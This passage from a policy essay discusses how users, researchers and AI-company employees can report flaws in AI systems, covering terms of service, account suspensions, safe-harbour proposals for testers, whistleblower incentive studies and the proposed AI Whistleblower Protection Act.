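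Some companies already ask users to look for faults. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies that had tried it. Some wanted evidence from users to help them argue for fairness work inside the company. A patient's complaint could therefore strengthen the chatbot engineer's case. The practitioners also worried about bad publicity, privacy and legal risk, and found that counting votes could hide the bias they were looking for. If 90 of 100 testers are men, most testers could still approve a chatbot that fails only women.

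### Finding somewhere to report a flaw

A user who finds a flaw in an AI system must first find out where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and developers often had two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. One form had 53 fields and another had seven.

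Several of these reporting systems accept only security vulnerabilities, so a patient who reports dangerous advice may be told that the report doesn't qualify. The systems also rarely pass reports to rival developers, even when the same flaw probably affects several models.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* invites users to report inaccurate, biased or harmful answers by email or with a thumbs-down button beside the answer. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), when a user presses the button, the company stores the related conversation and may train models on it, even if the user has opted out of training. It may be reasonable to accept this to get a fault fixed, but the conversation could contain a medical history.

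### Terms of service that forbid testing

The quickest way to ask 160 questions is to use a script, but the consumer terms of major developers generally forbid this. The table compares Anthropic's terms with OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Automated testing | Users may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" | No access "through a bot, script, or otherwise", except with an API key or explicit permission |
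| Safeguards | No bypassing of "any protective measures or safety mitigations" | No bypassing of "any of our systems or protective measures" |
| Closing an account | For a breach, a legal requirement or a risk of harm | Without notice, if the company believes the user broke the terms |
| Disputes | Individual arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days | Courts in San Francisco |
| Most a user can recover, where the law allows a limit | $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater |

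Companies have good reasons to ban automated access and attempts to get around safeguards. Scripts can overload a service or copy a model's answers to train a competitor, and people who get around safeguards often want to do harm. But a tester may need to use the same methods. Someone checking whether a chatbot will give a teenager advice on self-harm has to try to get past its safeguards.

An API key lets a customer's own software use a model under separate business terms. This solves part of the problem, because a researcher with a key could send the 160 questions to the underlying model. But a health chatbot usually adds its own instructions and filters, so testing the model alone might miss a fault in the product.

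Anthropic also prohibits conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". The company may have had fraud or abuse in mind, but a truthful report of a dangerous answer could also damage its reputation. Testers who compare models from different companies have several contracts to check, and *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) found substantial variation among the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

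### Closed accounts

A company can stop a test by closing the tester's account, which is much cheaper than a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, lost several accounts after showing that Midjourney's image generator could closely reproduce copyrighted pictures. Midjourney gave no warning or refund, and replacing the accounts soon cost hundreds of dollars.

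The threat of losing an account can also influence what people study. Researchers often need the same account for other work, so they may choose a safer question. Longpre and colleagues drew on informal discussions with people who had gone ahead with their research, and so couldn't count those who had given up.

Users can sometimes appeal, but in 2024 the researchers found evidence of an appeals process at only three of seven companies. Anthropic wasn't one of the three, though its current terms do mention an appeals process. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbids misuse of its reporting and appeals processes, including "manifestly unfounded submissions". An honest mistake shouldn't meet that description, but the rule may still discourage nervous users from submitting a report or appeal.

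### Arbitration, class-action waivers and settlements

Under OpenAI's US terms, most users who want to sue over harm from a chatbot must instead try to settle informally for 60 days and then take the dispute to a private arbitrator. They can still use a small-claims court. They can also opt out of arbitration by filling in a form within 30 days of opening the account, but few people expect a dispute that early.

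The terms also ban class actions, in which one case covers many people. Suppose 50,000 subscribers each paid $20 for a chatbot whose maker falsely promised equal accuracy for women and men. Together they lost $1 million, but hardly anyone will bring a case to recover $20. OpenAI groups similar arbitration claims into batches of up to 50 if enough people file through the same lawyers. This cuts costs, but each person still has to file.

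Companies say class actions mainly benefit lawyers. Among other developers, Anthropic has no arbitration clause in its consumer terms. Under xAI's *Terms of Service*, most disputes go to courts in two Texas counties, and users give up class actions where the law allows it.

A patient with a serious injury has more reason to sue alone, but may settle confidentially. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by several families who said that chatbots had harmed their children or contributed to their deaths. The terms weren't public. A family may need the money and prefer privacy, and the company avoids a trial it might lose. But if the health chatbot's maker settled with 20 patients this way, the next patient's lawyer might never learn that the company already knew about the fault.

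### Lawsuits and subpoenas against critics

Facebook used its terms of service against researchers at New York University in a dispute over political advertising. Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and their colleagues ran the Ad Observatory, whose volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the adverts Facebook showed them. In October 2020 Facebook told the researchers to stop. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its advert library and another research tool.

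Facebook said that the extension collected data from people who hadn't agreed to it, and that a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order required the company to protect privacy. The researchers replied that the extension recorded advertisers' names, not private users' details. The FTC then wrote to Facebook that the order didn't prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research, and the company conceded that the order hadn't forced it to close the accounts. Volunteers could keep using the extension, but the FTC's letter didn't restore the researchers' access.

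In July 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported a rise in hate speech on the site. X said the center had broken its terms by automatically collecting posts and had used someone else's login to reach data held by another company. It also accused the center of choosing misleading examples to scare off advertisers, and sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

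Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X had tried to use a contract to recover money it lost because advertisers believed the reports. It hadn't sued for defamation, which would have put the truth of the reports at issue. X appealed the dismissal.

The ruling didn't give researchers a general right to collect posts, and the lawsuit may have discouraged others before the judge dismissed it. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2023 report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, would sue them. X's 2026 terms still penalize automated collection, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

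In 2025, while Musk was suing OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit to a more commercial structure, the company subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of one of the nonprofits, Encode, said a sheriff's deputy brought the papers to his home during dinner. OpenAI requested his private messages about SB 53, a California bill that Encode was supporting. The Midas Project, a small watchdog, said OpenAI wanted a list of everyone the group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists.

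Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was coordinating them. It was fair to ask some of the groups about links to Musk, since the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena, had taken money from him years earlier. But those links don't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who had objected strongly to the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter, wrote of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great".

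Encode said it had no funding from Musk and refused to hand over the messages. According to Calvin, OpenAI never replied. OpenAI therefore seems to have learned little from Encode, but Encode, a small nonprofit, still had to find a lawyer and answer in the middle of a campaign.

### How software companies came to accept testers

Software companies once treated people who reported security holes in much the same way. In the late 1980s and 1990s, researchers shared the holes they found through email lists and online magazines, and some faced legal threats for it. Now many companies pay for such reports. In the usual arrangement, called coordinated disclosure, a tester tells the company privately, the company gets time to fix the hole, and the public then learns about it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) traces about 30 years of practice behind this arrangement.

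*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* explains why companies came to see outsiders' reports of security flaws as useful. Hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, and an attacker may find it anyway. Publishing the details later helps other engineers avoid the same mistake. Attitudes took decades to change, and the change remains incomplete. Some researchers still meet hostility, and some reward programmes restrict the work they are supposed to encourage. In 2021, for example, Missouri's governor threatened a reporter with prosecution for pointing out that a state website exposed teachers' social security numbers. The prosecutor brought no charges.

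This arrangement suits AI flaws less well. An engineer can usually reproduce a security hole in software and close it, but the chatbot gives a woman good advice 70% of the time, so it may do so when the company checks. The company's incentive also differs. A bank wants to hear about a hole before thieves do, but no thief will exploit a chatbot's poor advice to women. The chatbot's maker might hope that nobody notices, so goodwill alone is less likely to produce the same result.

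### A safe harbour for testers

Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers make two promises to people who test their systems in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue them and would waive the terms that forbid their research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to close their accounts and would restore any it had closed by mistake.

In return, testers would:

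- stay within the systems that the company has opened to testing;
- avoid invading anyone's privacy or disrupting the service;
- report what they find promptly;
- keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether testers had acted in good faith, so testers had to trust the company whose faults they were exposing. The researchers suggested letting universities or nonprofits approve testers in advance, or having an independent body help review appeals, so that the company would not be the only judge.

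A serious objection to a safe harbour for researchers is that abusers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what people do, not what they call themselves. Someone who uses a chatbot's instructions to commit fraud has broken both the law and the safe harbour's rules, so the company could still sue. It could also suspend a suspicious account and restore it if the research turned out to be real.

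This works well for most tests, but checking afterwards is too late if the model has already given someone dangerous instructions. A person could ask for help with a biological weapon, keep the answer and still submit a proper report. Companies have good reason to require advance approval for that kind of test, but much less reason to require it for questions about chest pain, which thousands of ordinary users ask anyway.

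Companies have adopted only parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained somewhat unclear. Anthropic allows security testing that it has authorised or that falls within its reward or disclosure programmes. Neither arrangement clearly protects a patient who writes a script to compare the advice an AI system gives to men and women.

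A company's promise can't protect testers from criminal charges. In October 2024, the US government refused researchers' request for a copyright exemption to study bias in AI models, partly because the main obstacles seemed to be companies' terms and account closures rather than copyright law.

### Flaw reports and rights to research or review

Longpre and others followed their safe harbour proposal with a reporting scheme in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They called for a standard flaw report, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them, and a centre that passes reports to every affected developer.

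FLARE-AI, the free reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built in 2026, puts much of this into practice. A user answers a few questions, downloads a report and can send it to several developers and public databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on its development, and several of the organisations consulted have agreed to connect to it. The researchers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

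The EU's Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers who study risks to society in the EU a legal right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines. They can study public data, and since October 2025 those approved by a national authority can also request internal data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. The rules apply only to services that the Commission has designated, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they almost certainly wouldn't cover a new health chatbot.

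In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that forbid or penalise users' reviews, and it counts a "performance assessment" as a review. If a developer punished a user for a truthful account of its chatbot's advice under a term that bans harming its reputation, the user could argue that the term was void. The Act doesn't protect clearly false statements or permit anyone to run a script. It also excludes employment contracts, so it wouldn't help the chatbot engineer.

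### How a patient could report the chatbot

Suppose the health chatbot has launched with the fault. A woman tells it she has nausea and pressure in her chest, and it advises her to rest. She goes to hospital anyway, where doctors find she is having a heart attack. After she recovers, she enters the same words for a man her age, and the chatbot advises calling an ambulance.

She can't prove a pattern from two answers, but she can write a report that lets someone else look for one.

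| What the report needs | What she could write |
|---|---|
| System | The chatbot's name and the version, if the app shows it |
| Access | The phone app, used in California |
| Time | The date and hour of both conversations |
| Exact words | The full text of each, with screenshots |
| Fault | It told a woman with heart-attack symptoms to rest |
| Comparison | It told a man with identical symptoms to call an ambulance |
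| Harm | She had a heart attack, and following the advice would have delayed treatment |
| Limits | She made one comparison and doesn't know how often this happens |
| Publicity | Whether she has told anyone else or plans to |

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know a model's version and how and where it was accessed, but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name. Organisations that receive reports also want to know about any publicity around the problem, because it affects how quickly they must act.

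She should send the report to the chatbot's maker and ask for a reply by a set date. She can also send it to a regulator without waiting for that reply. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration takes reports from patients about medical devices, which may include this chatbot. Britain's medicines regulator has a similar scheme called Yellow Card. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, accepts anonymous reports. Before submitting to a public database, she should remove her name and any medical details that readers don't need.

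The usual 90 days of silence would make little sense here. Secrecy gives a company time to fix a security flaw before attackers use it, but patients who know about this fault can protect themselves by ignoring advice to rest. If 500 women use the chatbot during a heart attack every four weeks, it would fail to send about 480 women to emergency care over 90 days. She could reasonably give the company a few days to add a warning before posting an honest review.

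## Designing protections and checking that they work

The engineer who found the chatbot's fault before launch risks a career by reporting it, far more than a patient, who risks little more than losing her account. Anyone who wants engineers to speak up has to reduce that risk or increase the good they expect speaking up to do.

### A simple model of the decision to speak

Suppose a person reports a problem when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

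*a × G + R > q × (C − K)*

On the left, *a* is the chance that the report gets the problem fixed, *G* is what the person would give up to see it fixed, and *R* is the expected reward. On the right, *q* is the chance of retaliation, *C* is what the person would lose from retaliation, and *K* is the average compensation, including cases where the person gets nothing.

In an invented example, the chatbot engineer would give up $200,000 to fix the chatbot and sees a 30% chance that a report will do it, so the expected benefit of reporting is worth $60,000 to the engineer. The chance of retaliation is 40%, and retaliation would cost the engineer $300,000. The engineer would have a 10% chance of recovering that sum in court, so the expected compensation is $30,000. The expected loss from reporting is therefore 40% of $270,000, or $108,000. Because this is more than the expected benefit, the engineer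 keeps quiet.

| What changes | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does the engineer report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60,000 | $108,000 | No |
| A law voids the NDA, which cuts the possible loss by $50,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | No |
| An anonymous channel cuts the chance of retaliation to 15% | $60,000 | $40,500 | Yes |
| An easier test of proof raises the chance of winning to 40% | $60,000 | $72,000 | No |
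| Courts award twice the loss | $60,000 | $96,000 | No |
| Easier proof and double awards together | $60,000 | $24,000 | Yes |
| A competent recipient raises the chance of a fix to 60% | $120,000 | $108,000 | Yes |
| A 5% chance of receiving 10% of a $5 million fine | $85,000 | $108,000 | No |

Easier proof and double awards would lead the engineer to report only when combined, because a large award means little to someone who expects to lose the case. The reward doesn't lead the engineer to report because the engineer probably won't receive it. If the chance of receiving it were 10%, the engineer would report, because reporting would be worth $2,000 more on average than staying silent.

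The result depends on the numbers chosen, and few people make this calculation before speaking up. But researchers can test the model's predictions. People should report more often when losing a job would hurt them less, and when a reward is larger or more likely. The model also applies to dishonest people. Someone with no real concern gains nothing from a fix, but may still want the reward or the protection from dismissal.

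### When losing a job costs less

In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested the first prediction with unemployment benefits, which US states set themselves and change at different times. Higher benefits reduce the income employees lose if they are fired, without changing how dangerous a workplace is or how likely an employer is to retaliate. The study found that employees made more safety complaints to the federal workplace-safety agency when benefits rose.

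The result supports the model, but unemployment benefits would make little difference to the engineer. California pays at most $450 a week, usually for up to 26 weeks, or $11,700. That would reduce the engineer's expected loss from $108,000 to about $103,000. An employer can also contest a claim by alleging misconduct. Data labellers earn far less, so the same money would matter more to them, but many are contractors and don't qualify.

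A fund for whistleblowers could pay part of a person's salary while their case continues. AIWI already offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers. Quick, certain support might persuade more people to report than a larger court award that might come years later.

### When reports can earn money

The False Claims Act lets people sue on the US government's behalf when someone defrauds it, and they usually keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos compared these lawsuits across federal appeals courts, some of whose rulings made it easier for whistleblowers to collect. Where the financial incentives were stronger, people filed more lawsuits, the government investigated for longer, and a larger share of cases led to a settlement or to the government joining the suit.

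If money had mainly attracted weak claims, the last two shares should have fallen. But a False Claims Act whistleblower normally needs a lawyer, who often gets paid only if the case succeeds and so has a reason to turn away weak cases. An online form offering the same reward might attract more bad reports.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study of 216 corporate frauds also suggests that these rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government is a major customer and the rewards are often available, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

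Rewards under the SEC's programme are much less certain. Beri and Baker note that the agency received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, or roughly one for every 530 tips. Someone with solid evidence has much better odds, since many tips are useless. The awards were also for tips from earlier years.

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), a laboratory study by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, tested whether paying people to report wrongdoing also weakens their moral reasons for doing so. Participants worked in an imaginary company whose manager could break the law in a way that benefited the company and harmed the public. Employees could report the manager, sometimes for a reward and sometimes knowing that other people would judge their choice. Rewards made reporting more likely and didn't substantially weaken the effect of expected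 approval. Employees who might be judged were more likely to report when the public understood the harm, but less likely when the public didn't.

That second finding matters for AI because the public may not understand why an engineer is worried about a model's training. However, the experiment's participants weren't risking their careers, and a review cited by Beri and Baker found conflicting evidence on whether payment crowds out moral motives.

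### When protection attracts false reports

In *Whistleblower protection* (2020), Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider studied dishonest reports in a laboratory experiment. Participants played employers who might break the law, employees who might report them, and prosecutors who decided whether to investigate. An unproductive employee facing dismissal had a reason to invent a report, because the law might then protect their job.

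When employees could get protection just by claiming to believe something was wrong, they made more reports, both true and false. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which made breaking the law safer for employers. These problems were smaller when protection depended on facts.

The damage can be large if investigators have little time. Suppose an office can investigate 50 reports and receives 40 true ones and 10 false ones. It finds all 40 real problems. A looser rule then brings in 60 true reports and 60 false ones. If the office picks 50 at random, it finds only about 25 real problems, despite receiving more true reports. If a quick check could first rule out 50 of the false reports, the office would find about 43.

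Strict rules can also harm an honest engineer who turns out to be wrong. If the matched test cases showed that badly written questions caused the chatbot's gap, a law that protected only true reports would leave the engineer open to retaliation for raising the concern. A reasonable-belief rule is a sensible compromise because it protects the engineer with 200 test cases but not a colleague who invents a danger the day before a performance review.

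### What 30 famous cases add

Beri and Baker took their 30 whistleblowers from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US charity. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields mostly from interviews and news reports. At least 26 of the 30 had a moral motive, and it was unclear whether the other four did. Eight had a financial motive, though only four had used a process that could have paid them. At least ten had a grudge.

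Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as noble. Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by comparing several accounts of each case, and they left fields blank when they weren't sure. They also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who named integrity, altruism and justice as their main motives, even though they could have received a share of the money. Half of the 26 reported stress-related health problems.

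All 30 cases involved successful reports, so people with grudges were evidently capable of telling the truth. This is a reason not to judge a report by the reporter's character.

Only four people (13%) sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it. The 13% figure is almost certainly too low for whistleblowers in general, because people who stay anonymous rarely become famous. It's therefore a poor argument against anonymous channels, which helped the chatbot engineer more than most other changes in the model did.

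Half of the whistleblowers first reported internally, but at least 83% made their final report to someone outside. At least 12 were discouraged because they doubted that anyone would act, and Beri and Baker had clear evidence on this factor in only 17 cases. In the model, this doubt corresponds to a low value of *a*, which protection from retaliation does not raise.

Even if the 30 were a fair sample of all whistleblowers, a sample this small would leave the 87% figure uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 70% to 95%. Because the sample contains only well-known successes, it also can't show which motives or protections lead people to speak up rather than stay silent.

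### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, clause by clause

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would change several parts of the model. The last column assumes the bill was law when the chatbot engineer reported the gap.

| Clause | What it provides | What it would mean for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security; security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI | Missed heart attacks could qualify without a broken law |
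| People | Current and former employees and independent contractors | The freelance tester would have the same rights |
| Recipients | Regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, members of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with power to investigate or act | No cover for telling METR or a newspaper |
| Belief | Reasonable belief | The test results should be enough |
| Retaliation | Bans dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting, harassment and other discrimination, including after the job ends | Could cover a bad reference |
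| Proof | The contributing-factor test | Much better odds than having to prove the main reason |
| Procedure | A complaint to the Department of Labor, then federal court if there is no final decision in 180 days | A jury could hear the case |
| Remedies | The job back, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs | A larger award than ordinary back pay |
| Waivers | No contract can remove these rights or force arbitration first | The arbitration agreement wouldn't apply |

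The definition of AI systems excludes common products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map software. A health chatbot probably doesn't fall under this exclusion, but a company that put one inside an ordinary fitness app might argue that it does.

The bill allows several years to bring a case in court, but a worker has to complain to the Department of Labor first. That complaint would follow the procedure in the aviation whistleblower law, which gives workers only 90 days to file. Unless Congress clarifies this, workers who rely on the longer period could miss the deadline.

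Under the bill's 180-day rule, a worker could leave a stalled investigation after six months. Investigations can take much longer than that. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of John Barnett, who had raised safety concerns at Boeing. The government's investigation took nearly four years, and the dispute was still unresolved when he died in 2024.

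Six senators, three from each party, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. Senator Coons's office (2025) said he supported it because technology companies know far more about their products' risks than regulators, researchers or the public do. AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* lists one Republican and six Democratic co-sponsors for the House version. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chair of the Senate committee responsible for it.

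In June 2026, Senators Grassley and Coons proposed protections nearly identical to those in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also mention whistleblower protections in a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. By early December 2026, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act had not become law. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it after 3 January 2027.

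### Proposed amendments

LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks the bill's most important feature is that it protects warnings about danger even when the company has broken no law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, also support the bill but want to delete the words about a failure to "appropriately respond". If those words stay, the engineer would have to show both that the chatbot was dangerous and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could then defend itself by citing the manager's plan for a later update, even if that plan was poor.

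The wording gives companies credit for dealing with a problem and discourages reports about dangers they have already fixed. But a regulator can consider the company's response when deciding whether to act. The engineer's protection shouldn't depend on predicting what a judge will think of that response.

Double back pay may also fall short at AI companies because a court could leave out equity. Gitau and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers' median pay is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, according to self-reported figures. Without equity, double back pay for one year would be between $479,000 and $624,000, which is roughly a normal year's pay for many engineers. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name equity explicitly because courts have disagreed about how to treat unvested shares.

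The effect is larger for someone with more to lose. Suppose retaliation would cost a senior researcher $2 million, including $1.7 million in equity, and the chances of retaliation and of winning are both 40%. If double damages cover only the other $300,000, the expected loss from speaking up is $704,000. If they also cover the equity, it falls to $160,000.

For workers on visas, losing a job does harm that money can't easily repair. An employee on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. The bill makes the same person wait up to 180 days before going to court. Gitau and colleagues propose temporary permission to stay and work while a complaint is pending. They would also let officials ask a court for a temporary order, which could keep the worker in the job until the final ruling.

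Their other main proposals would:

- protect outside evaluators who have access to a company's unreleased systems, even if the company doesn't pay them;
- cover breaches of state AI laws;
- protect people who refuse to break the law or who help a colleague report;
- presume retaliation when punishment follows within 90 days of a report;
- ban contract terms that discourage protected reports, as the SEC's rule already does for reports to the SEC;
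- protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when danger is imminent and serious;
- fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, and create criminal penalties for managers who retaliate deliberately.

Protecting evaluators is an especially good idea because they may see results that the company doesn't report to anyone else. It would also make more sense of work like Korbak's if Congress let evaluators receive protected reports, which this amendment doesn't clearly do.

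The penalties should be designed more carefully. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, a fine of 1% of revenue would be $50 million, which is enough to matter. But a company facing that fine for each violation, and managers facing prison, might fight every complaint instead of settling early. It might be better to reserve the largest fines for repeated or deliberate retaliation.

Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* suggests also protecting reports that a company has broken its own safety protocols. This would help employees who can more easily show that the company broke a clear internal rule than that it created a danger. Companies might respond by writing vaguer rules, so the change would work best alongside a law that specifies what the protocols must contain.

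### What a whistleblower office would add

The bill protects people who report to a regulator, but it doesn't create a regulator with AI expertise. A fully protected engineer could still send evidence to an official who doesn't know what to do with it.

Beri and Baker propose an office that would receive and investigate reports from across the AI industry. It would accept anonymous reports through lawyers or an online platform, pay whistleblowers a share of any fines, and advise people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation. It could also connect people who don't know about each other. Wilson and colleagues write that several Boeing whistleblowers had each noticed hazards without knowing that others had too, which made their concerns easier to dismiss one at a time.

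Such an office needs enough staff. Critics cited by Beri and Baker say the SEC's programme has only 30 to 50 people to sort its tips. With 24,980 tips a year, each person would have to handle about 500 to 830. At that rate, staff might be able to reject obvious nonsense, but not to find out whether a company has hidden a dangerous test result.

A program that pays whistleblowers a share of fines also needs the fines to be large. California's frontier AI law limits fines to $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, about what the chatbot engineer stands to lose in the model. If the product is dangerous but legal, there may be no fine. A fixed payment for information that leads to a safety improvement could reward those reports, although officials would have to decide how much each improvement was worth.

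An office could also help check compliance with international agreements. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe whistleblower programmes as one of six ways to verify limits on large-scale AI. These programmes are simple and have precedents, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 20 people know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is 64%, compared with 14% if only three know. A government that chose only loyal staff for a secret project could make both figures much lower.

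### The White House accord

Companies can make voluntary promises much faster than legislators can pass a law. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

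1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

None of the four measures, as Mascellino reports them, protects employees who raise concerns. The accord creates no legal requirements, although it allows that governments might later make the measures law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

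The accord could still help a worried employee, because an outside auditor and an independent committee give a warning two more ways to reach someone with influence. That depends on whether staff can speak to them freely. Koch and his co-writers doubt that they can, given OpenAI's October dismissals, and argue that a company that polices itself shares only what it wants to. They point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it.

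A promise not to punish staff for answering an auditor's questions wouldn't go out of date, although companies can reasonably reply that a law written now could soon do so because safety practices change quickly. The signatories could make that promise immediately, let auditors choose whom to interview in private, and have the board committee review any dismissal of someone who had recently raised a concern.

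### Secrets, security and motives

Companies worry that whistleblowers will reveal trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues answer that a test result showing danger may not be a trade secret, and that a confidential report to the authorities doesn't reach competitors. They also say there are few known cases of this happening. This point is weaker, since a company might prefer not to publicise such a leak.

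Their 2025 proposals would have kept the ban on disclosing trade secrets to the public. A year later, two of the same writers, Abra Ganz and Karl Koch, joined Gitau in asking Congress to protect some public disclosures. The two positions would be compatible if people could tell the public about a danger but not about how the model works.

A report that explains how to steal a model's weights would help a thief, and the bill lets an employee send it to any member of Congress. Some congressional offices won't have secure systems for handling it. The safest arrangement is for the first message to describe the danger in general terms and for trained officials to collect the technical evidence separately. Congress could require this while still protecting someone who makes an honest mistake about where to send a file.

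On bad-faith reports, Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed, because companies that expect fines whether or not they obey the law have less reason to obey it. That's true, but the experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues shows that false reports can also do harm by discouraging investigation. An office should therefore measure both how many reports are false and how often false reports succeed. It can withdraw protection from people who knowingly lie, but it shouldn't punish people for honest mistakes.

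Reward-seekers might wait for a violation to grow so that the fine will be larger. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay. It also gives people who first report inside their company 120 days to come to the agency and still have their report dated from when they made it internally. An AI office could copy both rules. It might also exclude auditors from rewards, since their job is already to find problems. The reward must be smaller than the fine. If a $1 million fine led to a $1.2 million reward, an employee and a company could arrange a violation and split the extra $200,000.

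### Measures that would show a scheme works

A company, regulator or whistleblower office could publish these figures every year.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness and trust | Staff and contractors who know where to report and say they would | People who distrust the company may not answer |
| Reports received | Reports per 1,000 workers, by subject and channel | A low number can mean safety or fear |
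| Speed | Days until a reply, and until a decision by someone who can act | Closing a case quickly isn't the same as fixing it |
| Outcomes | Reports that investigators confirmed, and reports that changed a product | The company may define "confirmed" narrowly |
| Anonymity | Anonymous reporters whose identity came out | The company may not admit that it knows |
| Retaliation | Complaints, confirmed cases and penalties for managers | Subtle punishment goes uncounted |
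| Careers | Reporters still employed a year later, with their pay and promotions | Some people leave by choice |
| False reports | Deliberate lies, counted separately from honest mistakes | A company may call unwelcome reports false |
| Missed warnings | Serious incidents that somebody had foreseen, and what happened to the warning | Hidden incidents don't appear |

The career figures need a comparison group. Suppose 50 people report concerns at one company, and 44 of them (88%) still work there a year later, compared with 92% of colleagues with similar jobs and earlier performance reviews. That gap amounts to two people and could easily be chance. The same gap among 1,000 reporters at 20 companies would mean 40 extra departures, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. A regulator is better placed than any single company to collect these figures, and combining them also makes individuals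 harder to identify.

Companies can't follow the careers of people whose names they don't know. If the people who made the reports agree, an outside office could do this by sending them a short questionnaire through the same secure inbox a year later.

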